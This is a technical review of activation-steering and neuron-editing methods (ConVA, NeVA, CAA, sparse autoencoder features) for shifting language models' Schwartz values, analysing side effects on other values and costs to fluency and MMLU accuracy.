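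The transfer score also can't distinguish perfect isolation from haphazard side effects. If steering moved only the target, all 380 changes would be zero and so would the score, but a method that shifted other values haphazardly could score zero too. The low scores of OPT and BiPO might therefore reflect disorderly side effects, as Abootorabi and colleagues believe, or simply small ones. The uncentred changes would distinguish the two, but they would still be rough because each value has only 20 test questions (a tenth of its 200 pairs), so one changed answer moves a score by 5 points.

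Across the seven methods and two base models, the transfer score had a correlation of 0.84 with fit to the circle and 0.78 with the rise in the target value. With 14 data points, a 95% interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.95, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. Steering strength could plausibly explain the transfer scores instead of fit, because the score grows with the size of the effects, and in Llama three of the four activation-difference methods raised their targets by more than twice as much as any output-optimising method. The exception, ODESteer, was about as weak as the output-optimising methods in Llama, but its effects still declined with distance around the circle, which suggests that strength is not the whole explanation.

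### What happens when people change one value

The case for using the circle as a standard rests on evidence from people. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) tested what happens to a person's other values when one changes. They used value self-confrontation, in which participants receive feedback suggesting that they fall short on a particular value. This tends to make people rate that value as more important. Participants rated a wide range of values before and after the feedback, including many that it did not cover.

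The unmentioned values changed as the circle predicts. Values with compatible motives became more important, values with opposing motives became less important, and values a quarter of the way round the circle stayed the same. In these experiments, a change in self-enhancement should therefore not affect openness or conservation, so the human pattern doesn't justify every kind of spillover.

In four more experiments, Maio and colleagues reminded people of a value without trying to change it, then observed their behaviour. People reminded of achievement did better on a puzzle and gave the experimenter less help, while those reminded of benevolence did the reverse. Reminders of security increased cleanliness and decreased curiosity, and reminders of self-direction had the opposite effects. Psychologists have had trouble replicating many priming effects of this kind, so the experiment on value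 change is stronger evidence.

People's values also shift together outside the laboratory. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, followed people over time in four studies, including one of 811 high school students. When one value became more important to a person, conflicting values became less important and compatible ones became slightly more important. Since that increase was slight, compatibility hardly explains the size of the effect if ConVA raised hedonism by 15 points while raising achievement by 22, although questionnaire ratings and judged answers are on different scales.

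Bardi and colleagues attribute the pattern to repeated conflict between values. Someone who comes to value both obedience and independence more will feel torn whenever a superior makes an objectionable request, and after enough of these conflicts tends to value one of them less. Adding a vector to a model's activations involves no such repeated conflict. If steering produces a similar pattern, the model presumably learned it from text written by people, and it may have learned only parts of it.

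Researchers commonly centre human ratings by subtracting each person's average, but a steered model's control success rates are uncentred and can all rise together. Comparing the two directly would be misleading, because a fall in a centred human score can correspond to a small rise in a model's uncentred one.

### Whether models show the human pattern at all

Prompting gives a closer match to people than steering vectors do. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values. Each model answered it 300 times under each of several prompts. The researchers then drew a map that places correlated values close together, and compared it with a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

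Given only the questionnaire, the models did not show the human structure. Some gave nearly the same answers every time, and others answered inconsistently on questions about the same value. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person with a certain value, such as someone who obeys all rules and laws, the mismatch between the maps fell from 0.42–0.92 to 0.10–0.23, where 0 is a perfect fit. Prompts that gave the model only a name or a short biography worked about as well in a few cases, but were less reliable.

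Rozen and colleagues also found that when a prompt named one value, its neighbours on the circle received high scores. Scores fell with distance from the prompted value, roughly following a sine curve in every model except Gemma 2 9B. The prompt mentioned only one value, so the models supplied the rest of the profile themselves. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) likewise found that populations of simulated people, each prompted with values, reproduced the circle. The match was better when the mix of values in the population resembled that of humans.

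These results show that models can portray a person whose values fit together, an ability they could have learned from descriptions of people. They are weaker evidence of what an added vector does when the model answers as an assistant. The contrast with the plain questionnaire suggests that the values form a circle mainly when a model plays a character.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derives five value factors for language models without starting from Schwartz's list, then compares them with the models' scores on Schwartz's values. The contrast between openness and conservation appears clearly. A risk-taking factor correlates at 0.58 with stimulation and 0.60 with self-direction, but at −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity. The contrast between self-enhancement and self-transcendence appears only partly. A social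 responsibility factor correlates at 0.65 with benevolence and −0.35 with power, but at 0.01 with achievement. Caring about others and seeking success therefore seem unrelated in these models, although they are in conflict on Schwartz's circle.

### Predicting side effects from the model itself

If a model's values only partly follow the human pattern, its own behaviour may be a better guide to which changes count as faults. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separately mapped the values of two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Their 17 values come from a collection of psychological questionnaires and differ from Schwartz's ten. They include achievement, empathy, resilience, social cynicism and breadth of interest.

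They scored the models on all 17 values under 2,525 combinations of a role and a single feature. The role was a short description in the prompt giving a name, gender, job and personality type. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, and they amplified it a hundredfold. An algorithm then searched the scores for pairs of values that remained related after accounting for the other values, and linked them with arrows to form a causal graph. If the graph has a path from empathy to understanding, a change in empathy should also change understanding.

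For comparison, GPT-4o wrote a graph based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. Kang and colleagues tested both graphs on roles and questions they had not used to build the first. The table shows how often values changed when a graph implied they should and when it implied they should not.

| Model and method | Model's own graph, change predicted | Model's own graph, no change predicted | GPT-4o's graph, change predicted | GPT-4o's graph, no change predicted |
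|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The model's own graph does better in every row. GPT-4o's graph does worse than having no graph, since the values it predicted would stay the same changed more often than those it predicted would change. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ from human theories. The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, because GPT-4o's predictions about 17 mostly different values are a poor substitute for Schwartz's theory or for data from people.

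Even with the better graph, values predicted not to change still changed about half the time. Some of these changes may be noise, since any difference in score counted as a change, and the percentages don't measure direction or size. The causal interpretation is also uncertain, because a role prompt can alter several values at once and make two values look causally linked when both are only responding to the prompt.

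Amplifying a feature changed an average of 4.3 values in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama, compared with 14.6 and 7.7 for role prompts. This is the main evidence for the paper's claim of fewer side effects, but the difference partly reflects the choice of comparison, since a new job and personality ought to change many values. Researchers can use the graph to predict side effects and choose a feature whose likely effects are acceptable. Kang and colleagues did not compare features chosen with the graph against features chosen without it.

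### Stating the allowed changes in advance

Whether a side effect is a fault depends on what the steered model is for. If the model simulates survey respondents, its values should move together as they do in people, so it would be a poor simulation if it became more achievement-minded without becoming less benevolent. But a developer who steers a careers assistant toward achievement has no reason to want it to become less caring, even though ambitious people are sometimes less caring.

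Evaluators should state before testing which values may move, in which direction and by how much, for the intended use. Otherwise, they can use the circle to excuse too much after the fact. They can attribute a rise in a neighbouring value to compatibility and a fall in an opposing value to conflict, and they can put hedonism in whichever group makes the result look better.

The statement for the careers assistant might look like this. The limits are invented, and the last column uses the estimated changes for LLaMA-3-8B with ConVA.

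| Value | Allowed change in points | Reason | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Rise of at least 20 | Purpose of the steering | +22, passes |
| Power | Between −5 and +5 | Advice should not favour status or control | +2, passes |
| Hedonism | Between −5 and +5 | Not part of the purpose | +15, fails |
| Benevolence | Any rise, or a fall of up to 5 | Advice should still consider other people | +22, passes |

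For hedonism and benevolence, these verdicts are the opposite of those based on the circle. For simulated survey respondents, the statement would instead require benevolence to fall and allow hedonism to rise a little, and the same model would fail on benevolence. It might also fail on hedonism, because such rises are so small in people.

The limits should apply to the uncentred changes in score, because users encounter those. Centred scores are still useful for checking whether benevolence rose only because the model says "yes" more often. If so, the pass in the table means little.

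A change also has to be measured precisely enough to compare with its limit, because a rise that is not statistically significant could still be large. Showing that the score for power stays within 5 points requires the whole confidence interval for its change to lie between −5 and +5, and 100 questions per value are too few to make the interval that narrow.

The circle can give a first guess about which values to watch, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a trial run on the model itself is a better guide. A researcher can steer the model at the intended strength on one set of questions, see which values move, decide which changes are acceptable for the intended use, and then check on new questions that the changes stay within those limits.

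## Editing neurons instead of adding a vector

If steering moves another value too far in a trial run, a researcher can reduce the strength, but this also weakens the effect on the target value. NeVA, a method from Yang and colleagues, rescales the activations of a small share of feed-forward neurons instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. Yang and colleagues reason that changing only the neurons tied to achievement should leave power and stimulation unchanged. Whether this works depends on what else those neurons add to the residual stream.

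### How NeVA chooses and edits neurons

NeVA starts from the same matched texts as ConVA, 100 pairs per value. At each layer, Yang and colleagues train a probe on the residual stream at the last token, using 70% of the texts, and test it on the other 30%. They keep a layer only if its probe is at least 95% accurate, which means at most three errors on the 60 test texts.

ConVA adds the probe's direction to the stream, whereas NeVA uses it only to score neurons. A neuron's score is the cosine between its fixed output vector v and the probe's weights w:

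s = cos(v, w)

A positive activation of that neuron moves the stream toward the value if s is positive and away from it if s is negative. NeVA ranks the neurons in each layer by the magnitude of s and keeps the top share. The ranking uses only the probe and the model's weights, so it doesn't require running the model on a large set of texts to see which neurons respond.

For LLaMA-3-8B, NeVA selects 3% of the feed-forward neurons in each of the 16 layers from 11 to 26. Each layer has 14,336 of these neurons, so NeVA selects about 430 per layer and roughly 6,900 in total, which is 1.5% of all the feed-forward neurons in the model.

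During generation, NeVA replaces each selected activation m with

m′ = m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β)

where sign gives +1 or −1 and β is the editing strength. Yang and colleagues set β to 0.9 for nine of the ten values in LLaMA-3-8B and to 1 for hedonism. At 0.9, the rule multiplies every selected activation by either 1.9 or 0.1:

| Output vector points | Activation | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
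| Toward the value | Positive | 1.9 | Stronger push toward the value |
| Toward the value | Negative | 0.1 | Weaker push away from it |
| Away from the value | Positive | 0.1 | Weaker push away from it |
| Away from the value | Negative | 1.9 | Stronger push toward the value |

All four cases occur in practice. In LLaMA models, an activation is the product of two numbers that the neuron computes, so it is often negative.

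### The edit is also a steering vector

Since m × sign(m) is just the size of m, written |m|, the rule simplifies to

m′ = m + β × |m| × sign(s)

The layer's output is the sum of each activation times its output vector, so for K selected neurons the edit changes that output by

β × [ |m₁| sign(s₁) v₁ + |m₂| sign(s₂) v₂ + … + |m_K| sign(s_K) v_K ]

The layer adds this to the residual stream, exactly as if someone had added a steering vector there. To see how far it moves the probe's score, take its product with w. Multiplying v·w by sign(s) makes it positive, so

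change in score = β × [ |m₁| |v₁·w| + |m₂| |v₂·w| + … + |m_K| |v_K·w| ]

No term can be negative, so at every layer the edit moves the stream toward the value, as measured by the probe, unless all the selected neurons are inactive. Yang and colleagues describe NeVA as changing the size of neurons' contributions without introducing new directions. This is true of each neuron, but the changes usually add up to a direction different from any single neuron's.

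Another value has its own probe, with weights w₂, and its score changes by

β × [ |m₁| sign(s₁) (v₁·w₂) + |m₂| sign(s₂) (v₂·w₂) + … + |m_K| sign(s_K) (v_K·w₂) ]

These terms can have either sign. NeVA leaks when the neurons it selects for one value also write toward another, and it leaks most when those neurons are active. The selection step doesn't check for this because it doesn't use the other nine probes.

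Suppose the stream holds two numbers, one for achievement and one for power, and NeVA has selected three neurons to strengthen achievement. The table shows their activations on two questions, before and after an edit at strength 0.9.

| Neuron | Output vector | Cosine with achievement | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 → 3.8 | 0.5 → 0.95 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.95 | 2 → 3.8 |
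| C | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 1 → 0.1 | −0.5 → −0.95 |
| Change in the stream | | | (2.88, −0.27) | (2.25, 0.81) |

On the first question, achievement rises by 2.88 and power falls slightly. On the second, neuron B, which writes toward both values, is the most active, so power rises 36% as much as achievement. With NeVA, this percentage depends on which neurons the question activates, whereas a fixed vector would give the same percentage for both questions.

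Another difference is that NeVA's edit grows with the activations of the selected neurons, whereas ConVA's edit shrinks as the probe's score rises and stops at the threshold. If a passage about a promotion doubles the activity of NeVA's selected neurons, the edit doubles as well. This could help to isolate the target value, because neurons that are barely active on a question about family holidays contribute little there. But it also means that no threshold stops the edit once an answer already favours the value, and the steered text might even activate the same neurons further as it goes on.

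### Few neurons can still make a broad change

Editing only 3% of the neurons can still affect the whole residual stream, because each neuron writes to all of it. In LLaMA-3-8B, editing even one neuron can change all 4,096 numbers in the stream.

The selected neurons may also have little to do with the value individually, since NeVA keeps the top 3% however low their scores are. If the neurons' output vectors pointed in random directions, the top 3% would still have cosines with the probe of at least 0.034 in absolute value, and about 0.04 on average. A neuron with a cosine of 0.04 writes almost entirely in directions perpendicular to the probe.

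Together, such neurons can nonetheless produce a vector close to the probe's direction. If K neurons are equally active, all have output vectors of the same length and a cosine of size c, and the rest of what they write is random, then the cosine between the total change and the probe is

c√K / √(1 + (K − 1)c²)

With c = 0.04 and K = 430, this is 0.64. In this extreme case, NeVA would rebuild much of ConVA's vector from unrelated neurons and inherit much of that vector's leakage. The real cosines are presumably higher, since training probably produced some neurons that write toward achievement. Yang and colleagues do not report them.

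Anyone with the probes and the weights could check how much the selected neurons for different values overlap before generating any text. Two unrelated lists of 430 neurons from the same layer would share about 13 by chance. If the lists for achievement and power shared 200, with the same signs, the edit for one would largely be an edit for the other. Separate lists would suggest less leakage but wouldn't rule it out, because the achievement edit could still change many neurons just below the cut-off for power, and their combined effect could be large.

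A possible improvement, based on the same calculation, is to leave out neurons whose output vectors also point toward a value that must not change. In the example, leaving out neuron B would prevent the rise in power on the second question but would also make the rise in achievement smaller. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### What the target results establish

NeVA clearly strengthens the value it targets. In LLaMA-3-8B, Yang and colleagues report that NeVA had the highest control success rate on all ten values, with especially large gains for benevolence, universalism and self-direction. For achievement, the rate was 6% without steering, 28% with ConVA and 52% with NeVA. ConVA had little effect on some values, including power and conformity. CAA's results were more even across values, but Yang and colleagues also write that it fell short of NeVA on "most values", so NeVA's lead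 may be very small on one or two. NeVA also brought significant gains in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. It takes about 5 seconds for 50 prompts, while ConVA can take almost that long for one prompt and is hard to run in batches.

The published answers include one convincing success and one doubtful one. Asked whether Ava should attend a celebrity chef's cooking class or a community workshop, the unconvincing baselines weigh up both options, while the model edited for hedonism recommends the class because she deserves a luxurious treat. That reason is hedonistic, and a greater readiness to say "yes" would not explain it. Asked whether Alex should join a company retreat or take a holiday, the model edited for conformity recommends the retreat because it builds trust and friendships among colleagues. Those reasons sound more like benevolence than a wish to avoid breaking social rules, yet the answer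 would probably count as a success for conformity.

As a control, Yang and colleagues edited the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and the target scores stayed close to those of the unedited model. They conclude that the selected neurons play a functional role in expressing the value.

The control is weaker than it looks, because the sign rule makes random neurons push toward the value too, only less. If output vectors were random, the cosine between a randomly chosen neuron's output vector and the probe would average about 0.012 in absolute value, compared with 0.04 for the top 3%. At equal activity, the random neurons would move the probe's score about a third as far as the selected ones. The result therefore shows that a smaller push has little effect, which could be true even if the selected neurons differed from the others only in their angle to the probe. A better control would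 edit enough random neurons to raise the probe's score by the same amount as the selected neurons do.

The comparison with ConVA also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how strongly it was applied. All of ConVA's answers for achievement were still fluent, so Yang and colleagues could probably have applied it more strongly. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) handles this problem by comparing steering methods at settings that shift the model's output probabilities equally. Such a comparison might narrow NeVA's lead, although NeVA may still be the better method.

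Yang and colleagues list the best settings for each method and value but mention no separate questions for choosing them, so they may have tuned on the test questions. This is less of a concern for NeVA than for the other methods because its settings barely vary. They are identical for nine values in both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while CAA's multipliers differ sixfold between values.

The evidence that NeVA isolates the target value is much weaker. Yang and colleagues compared its leakage only with that of ConVA without its gate, and only in LLaMA-3-8B. NeVA's average leakage ratio was about 40% lower, but its larger gains in the target values lower the ratio even where other values move just as far. The prompts were all single questions, so the tests would miss any effect that builds up over a conversation, as could happen if steered text further activates the selected neurons.

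### Value neurons found in other ways

NeVA chooses neurons by what they write. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, choose them by when they are active. They gave models a description of someone who holds a value, or of someone who holds its opposite, and asked the model to answer everyday questions as that person. For each neuron they compared how often its activation was positive under the two descriptions:

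δ = share of prompts with a positive activation, value described − the same share, opposite described

A neuron counts as supporting the value if δ is at least 3 percentage points, and as opposing it if δ is −3 points or lower. To strengthen the value, Su and colleagues multiply each supporting neuron's activation by 1 + γδ and set positive activations of opposing neurons to zero. They usually set γ to 2, so a neuron with a δ of 20 points gets a multiplier of 1.4. Unlike NeVA's rule, this one doesn't use the neurons' output vectors, so it doesn't guarantee a move toward the value in the residual stream.

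It worked all the same. Su and colleagues edited neurons for Schwartz's four higher-order groups and had a judge model score how strongly the answers expressed the group, from 1 to 5. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B on their own questions:

| Group edited and scored | Edited to strengthen it | Edited to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 |
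| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 |

When strengthening a group, the method beat the best of three older ways of locating neurons by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Scores rose steadily as the number of edited neurons increased from 10 to 50, while editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference. Fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in a layer (under 58 of 14,336) passed the threshold, and most of them were in layers around the 15th. NeVA edits more than seven times as many per layer.

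This is good evidence that a small number of neurons can shift a value, but it doesn't show whether other values shift too. The table reports scores only for the group each edit targeted, so the results would look the same if strengthening self-enhancement also strengthened conservation. Working with groups also hides leakage within them, because an edit meant to encourage self-direction would count as successful if it raised stimulation.

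Han and colleagues select neurons much as NeVA does, but use two vectors per value, an intrinsic one from the model's uninstructed answers and a prompted one from its instructed answers. They keep the neurons whose output vectors have the largest projections onto the plane containing both. They classify neurons within 30° of the direction common to both vectors as shared, and those close to the contrast between the two as unique to one. Multiplying the activations of either kind made models express the value more, and the shared neurons often had the larger effect.

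Their analysis of the common directions gives a reason to expect leakage from neurons like these. In layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions account for 72.5% of the variation among the ten values' common directions, compared with 22% if the directions were perpendicular. The arrangement also resembles Schwartz's circle, most clearly for the four groups, so the directions for benevolence and universalism are close together. A neuron that writes strongly along one will usually write along the other too. Choosing neurons by their angle to these directions therefore can't be expected to separate neighbouring values, however few neurons the method keeps.

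Automatically generated descriptions of the neurons also suggest that they respond to broad themes. Some shared neurons for universalism respond to societal ideals and collective welfare, and some neurons specific to the intrinsic achievement vector respond to personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks. A passage about starting a business could activate these achievement neurons whether its theme is achievement or self-direction.

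### Sparse autoencoder features

Neurons may simply be the wrong units. Many respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call being polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder, a second network with far more units than the residual stream has numbers, tries to split the model's activations into cleaner parts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the residual stream h into a long list of feature activations z, and a decoder rebuilds the stream from them:

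h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + b

Each feature has a fixed direction d, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the number of active features, so most features are zero on any one token. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one concept.

To steer with feature f, the researcher sets its activation to a chosen number a, rebuilds the stream, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Everything cancels except the feature that changed:

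h′ = h + (a − z_f) d_f

This again adds a steering vector. If the feature's activation is 20 and the researcher sets it to 100, the residual stream moves by 80 times d. The method isolates a value only if d is a better direction than the ones CAA or a probe finds, and if later layers do not spread its effect.

Good features can steer well, but finding them is difficult. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that features vary widely in how useful they are for steering. Sparse autoencoders had lost to simple baselines on AxBench, an earlier benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The features then performed almost as well on AxBench as a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting still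 did better.

AxBench rates whether an answer includes the target concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. If steering toward baseball also made a model talk about football, its score might not fall, so these results don't show whether steering affects other concepts. The targets were also topics, which may be easier to link to a single feature than a value such as tradition.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, study moral foundations, which are closer to values. They examined care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they built a vector from short moral scenarios, picked the sparse features with the highest cosine similarity to it, and steered with the sum of those features' directions. Both the full vectors and the sparse features shifted behaviour related to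 the foundations predictably. Yu and colleagues consider the foundations partly disentangled in the models because individual features had clear links to particular foundations.

A sum of such features may leak nearly as much as the vector used to choose them. Ten features that each have a cosine of 0.3 with that vector, and nothing else in common, add up to a direction whose cosine with it is about 0.7, by the formula for neurons above. Yu and colleagues also picked the features by contrasting violations of each foundation with breaches of convention. This avoids setting one foundation against another, but it leaves in anything that all moral violations share, so a feature for general wrongness could be selected for every foundation.

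Kang and colleagues found that amplifying one feature moved about four of 17 values. They had picked the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt, rather than features that each represented a single value, and then recorded what each one did. For example, amplifying feature 1312 in Gemma-2B made the model's answers favor achievement less. They no longer recommended carrying on until everything is perfect, and could endorse doing nothing. A search for features specific to one value might find some that move fewer values.

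Each feature's effects were fairly consistent, though for a given feature and value, about one in five changed answers went against the main direction. Kang and colleagues also compared how often each feature raised, lowered or did not change a value in two sets of roles, using different questions for each set. For most features in Gemma the two patterns were similar, with average cosines of 0.79 to 0.94 across ten values. For feature 1312 the average was 0.66, and for its effect on social cynicism the cosine was only 0.10. A researcher who chose that feature for its side effects in the first set of roles could not have relied on it to affect social cynicism the same way in the second.

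## What steering costs in fluency and general ability

Besides causing leakage, steering can make a model's answers worse. Stronger steering makes the answers more likely to favour the target value, but it also disturbs other information in the residual stream that the model needs to write a good answer.

### Why stronger steering damages the text

Training fits the later layers to the activations that ordinary text produces. Suppose that on nearly all text, the stream's position along the achievement direction lies between −2 and 2. A push of 1 moves the position from 0.5 to 1.5, roughly where a passage about ambition might put it, so later layers can process it normally. A push of 6 moves it to 6.5, a position that no training text produced. Training hasn't shaped how the layers respond there, and neurons that usually stay inactive may switch on and add irrelevant signals to the stream.

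A large push also drowns out the rest of the stream. LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models rescale the stream to a roughly constant size before each attention or feed-forward part reads it, so a longer stream means that everything already in it shrinks. If the push is perpendicular to the stream and r times as long, the original content shrinks to

1 / √(1 + r²)

of its former size. A push half as long as the stream leaves the original content at 89%, one of equal length leaves it at 71%, and one three times as long leaves it at 32%.

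Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered models that were writing summaries. They attribute the damage at high strengths to activations leaving their usual range, but this is an inference, since they measured only the summaries. They also found that summaries focused more on a chosen topic as the steering strength rose to 2, but at 5 the text had degraded so much that the topic scores fell too.

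### Choosing a strength for NeVA

Yang and colleagues steered LLaMA-3-8B toward achievement and varied NeVA's two settings one at a time: the share of neurons edited in each chosen layer and the editing strength β. The table gives the control success rate (CSR) and the share of answers that a judge model rated fluent.

| Method | Share of neurons edited | β | CSR | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | 6% | 100% |
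| ConVA | – | – | 28% | 100% |
| NeVA | 1% | 0.9 | 33% | 100% |
| NeVA | 2% | 0.9 | 47% | 98% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.9 | 52% | 98% |
| NeVA | 4% | 0.9 | 63% | 98% |
| NeVA | 5% | 0.9 | 64% | 93% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.6 | 36% | 100% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.7 | 47% | 99% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.8 | 49% | 97% |
| NeVA | 3% | 1.0 | 61% | 98% |

Increasing the share of neurons from 1% to 5% raises CSR from 33% to 64% and lowers fluency from 100% to 93%. Most of the fluency loss comes in the last step, from 4% to 5%, which raises CSR by only one point.

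One way to choose a setting is to fix a minimum fluency and take the setting with the highest CSR among those that meet it. If at least 98% of answers must be fluent, the choice is a share of 4%, which gives a CSR of 63%. If every answer must be fluent, the choice is a share of 3% with β at 0.6, which gives a CSR of 36%, still eight points above ConVA at the same fluency.

Yang and colleagues instead chose a share of 3% and a β of 0.9, which they describe as balanced. On these figures, raising either the share to 4% or β to 1 gives a higher CSR at the same fluency. They published the sweep only for achievement, but they wanted a setting that kept answers fluent for all ten values. They may therefore have had a good reason for their choice, since a share of 4% might have damaged the answers for another value.

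An answer is useful only if it is fluent and favours the target, and the two percentages limit how many answers can be both. At a share of 4%, 63% of answers favour achievement and 2% are not fluent, so between 61% and 63% are useful. At 5%, the range is 57% to 64%. Going from 4% to 5% could therefore raise the percentage of useful answers by at most three points or lower it by up to six. Counting the answers that meet both conditions would give the exact figure.

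Small differences in the table mean little if each setting has 100 answers, as the test's design implies. Fluency goes from 99% to 97% and back to 98% as β rises from 0.7 to 0.9, which probably reflects one or two borderline answers. Even the fall from 98% to 93% is only five answers. Choosing the best of the nine NeVA settings on the test questions will also tend to make that setting look better than it is.

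Yang and colleagues also don't report leakage or general ability at the other settings in the sweep, so a share of 4% is the better choice only for someone who cares about achievement and grammar alone.

### What a fluency score leaves out

Yang and colleagues measured fluency with a judge prompted to check only for obvious grammatical problems and to ignore whether the answer was logical or complete. By this measure, NeVA kept more than 97% of answers fluent for every value in LLaMA-3-8B, while fluency under CAA fell noticeably for several values.

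Judge models appear to be good at the narrow task of checking fluency. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar fluency prompt and compared its judgments with those of human raters in a user study. Their published agreement figures imply that GPT-4o caught 13 of the 14 answers that most raters found ungrammatical, and wrongly rejected four of the other 286. Each rater considered 85% or 86% of CAA's answers fluent, compared with 99% or 100% of ConVA's.

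But an answer can pass this test and still be wrong or strange. When Yang and colleagues used NeVA to strengthen hedonism, the model answered the question about Ava's cooking class by claiming to be her personal assistant. Nothing in the question suggests this, but the sentence is grammatical and so counts as fluent.

The summarisation study by Braun and colleagues shows how serious such errors can become. They had 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 texts per setting. For each property they wanted to control, such as topic, sentiment or readability, they built a vector by averaging activation differences over 100 contrast pairs, as in CAA. They then compared the summaries with reference summaries and measured how predictable and repetitive the text was.

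As steering strength increased, the models first made up facts that suited the steering. A model steered toward positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the source, and one steered toward negative sentiment invented unpleasant details. At higher strengths, the text broke down into repeated words associated with the steering direction. A grammar check would probably catch this breakdown but miss many of the invented facts.

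Steering Llama 8B for sentiment barely changed how closely its summaries matched the reference summaries at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but the match worsened steadily outside that range. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. This is encouraging for steering larger models, though the tests did not involve human values.

Braun and colleagues found that models made up far more information when steered for sentiment than for readability. They suggest the reason is that sentiment concerns what a text says, while readability concerns its style. Values are closer to sentiment, so a model steered toward security might, for instance, exaggerate the danger of a career change in fluent English. Testing for this would require questions that involve both the value and checkable facts. Fluency scores and dilemmas without a right answer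 would not be enough.

Steering does less damage if it stops once the text expresses the target. Braun and colleagues tested a version that adds nothing at tokens whose activations already lie further toward the target than those of the average positive training example. In Gemma 4B, this version degraded the summaries less but also gave weaker control. ConVA similarly adds nothing at tokens where its probe has already reached the threshold.

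### General ability on a multiple-choice exam

Yang and colleagues tested general ability with the MMLU exam. They included supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the desired answers. Every score except the unsteered model's is an average over the ten target values.

| Model | Unsteered | SFT | CAA | ConVA | NeVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
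| LLaMA-3-8B | 65.7% | 63.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 49.2% | 47.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 70.2% | 65.7% | 72.3% | 72.8% |

NeVA does not consistently preserve ability better than the steering methods it is meant to improve on. In LLaMA-3-8B, it ties with ConVA at 64.1% and trails CAA, which scores 65.0%. Averaged over the three models, ConVA loses 0.4 points and NeVA 0.5. NeVA has a stronger steering effect for a similar loss, at least in LLaMA-3-8B, where it raised achievement by 46 points and ConVA by 22.

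CAA's largest loss is 6.9 points, in Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so CAA removed about a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing. SFT lost only 2.4 points in Qwen, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' statement that SFT causes the largest loss in every model. The steering strength they chose may explain CAA's result. They used a multiplier of 0.3 for seven of the ten values in Qwen, compared with two in LLaMA-3-8B and none in LLaMA-2-13B. Multipliers are not strictly comparable between models, but a smaller one in Qwen would probably have reduced ability less and moved the target values less.

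A few steered models score slightly higher than the unsteered ones. The differences are at most 0.7 points, so they may be chance.

An average over ten steering targets can hide a large loss from one of them. A mean loss of 1.6 points could mean that every target lowers the score by about 1.6 points, or that one lowers it by 16 and the others have no effect. Averages over subjects have the same problem. Steering toward tradition might affect questions about religion or history more than those about chemistry, and a single score would not show the difference.

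Multiple-choice questions also require the model to produce only one of four letters, so the test may miss errors that build up over a long answer as the model continues from its own steered text. A model could keep its MMLU score while losing the ability to follow detailed instructions or finish a calculation. Because most of the exam is unrelated to the target value, the score is also weak evidence of whether the model gets its facts right in the answers that steering influences most.

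### ConVA's gate

The simplest way to protect a model's ability on unrelated questions is not to steer its answers to them. ConVA does this with a gate that scores how strongly a prompt involves the target value, and it steers the answer only if the score exceeds a threshold. For the gate, Jin and colleagues used an existing model built to detect human values in arguments.

They tested the gate in Llama-2-7b-chat on four MMLU subjects that they considered unrelated to Schwartz's values: jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics.

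| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 47.6% |
| ConVA without the gate | 27.2% |
| ConVA with the gate | 45.5% |

Without the gate, the model did little better than guessing. The gate recovered about 90% of the loss. If the average loss per steered question is the same with and without the gate, the gate probably allowed steering on roughly one question in ten, which would account for the remaining 2.1 points. Steering may have been appropriate for some of those questions, since a question about business ethics can easily involve power or benevolence.

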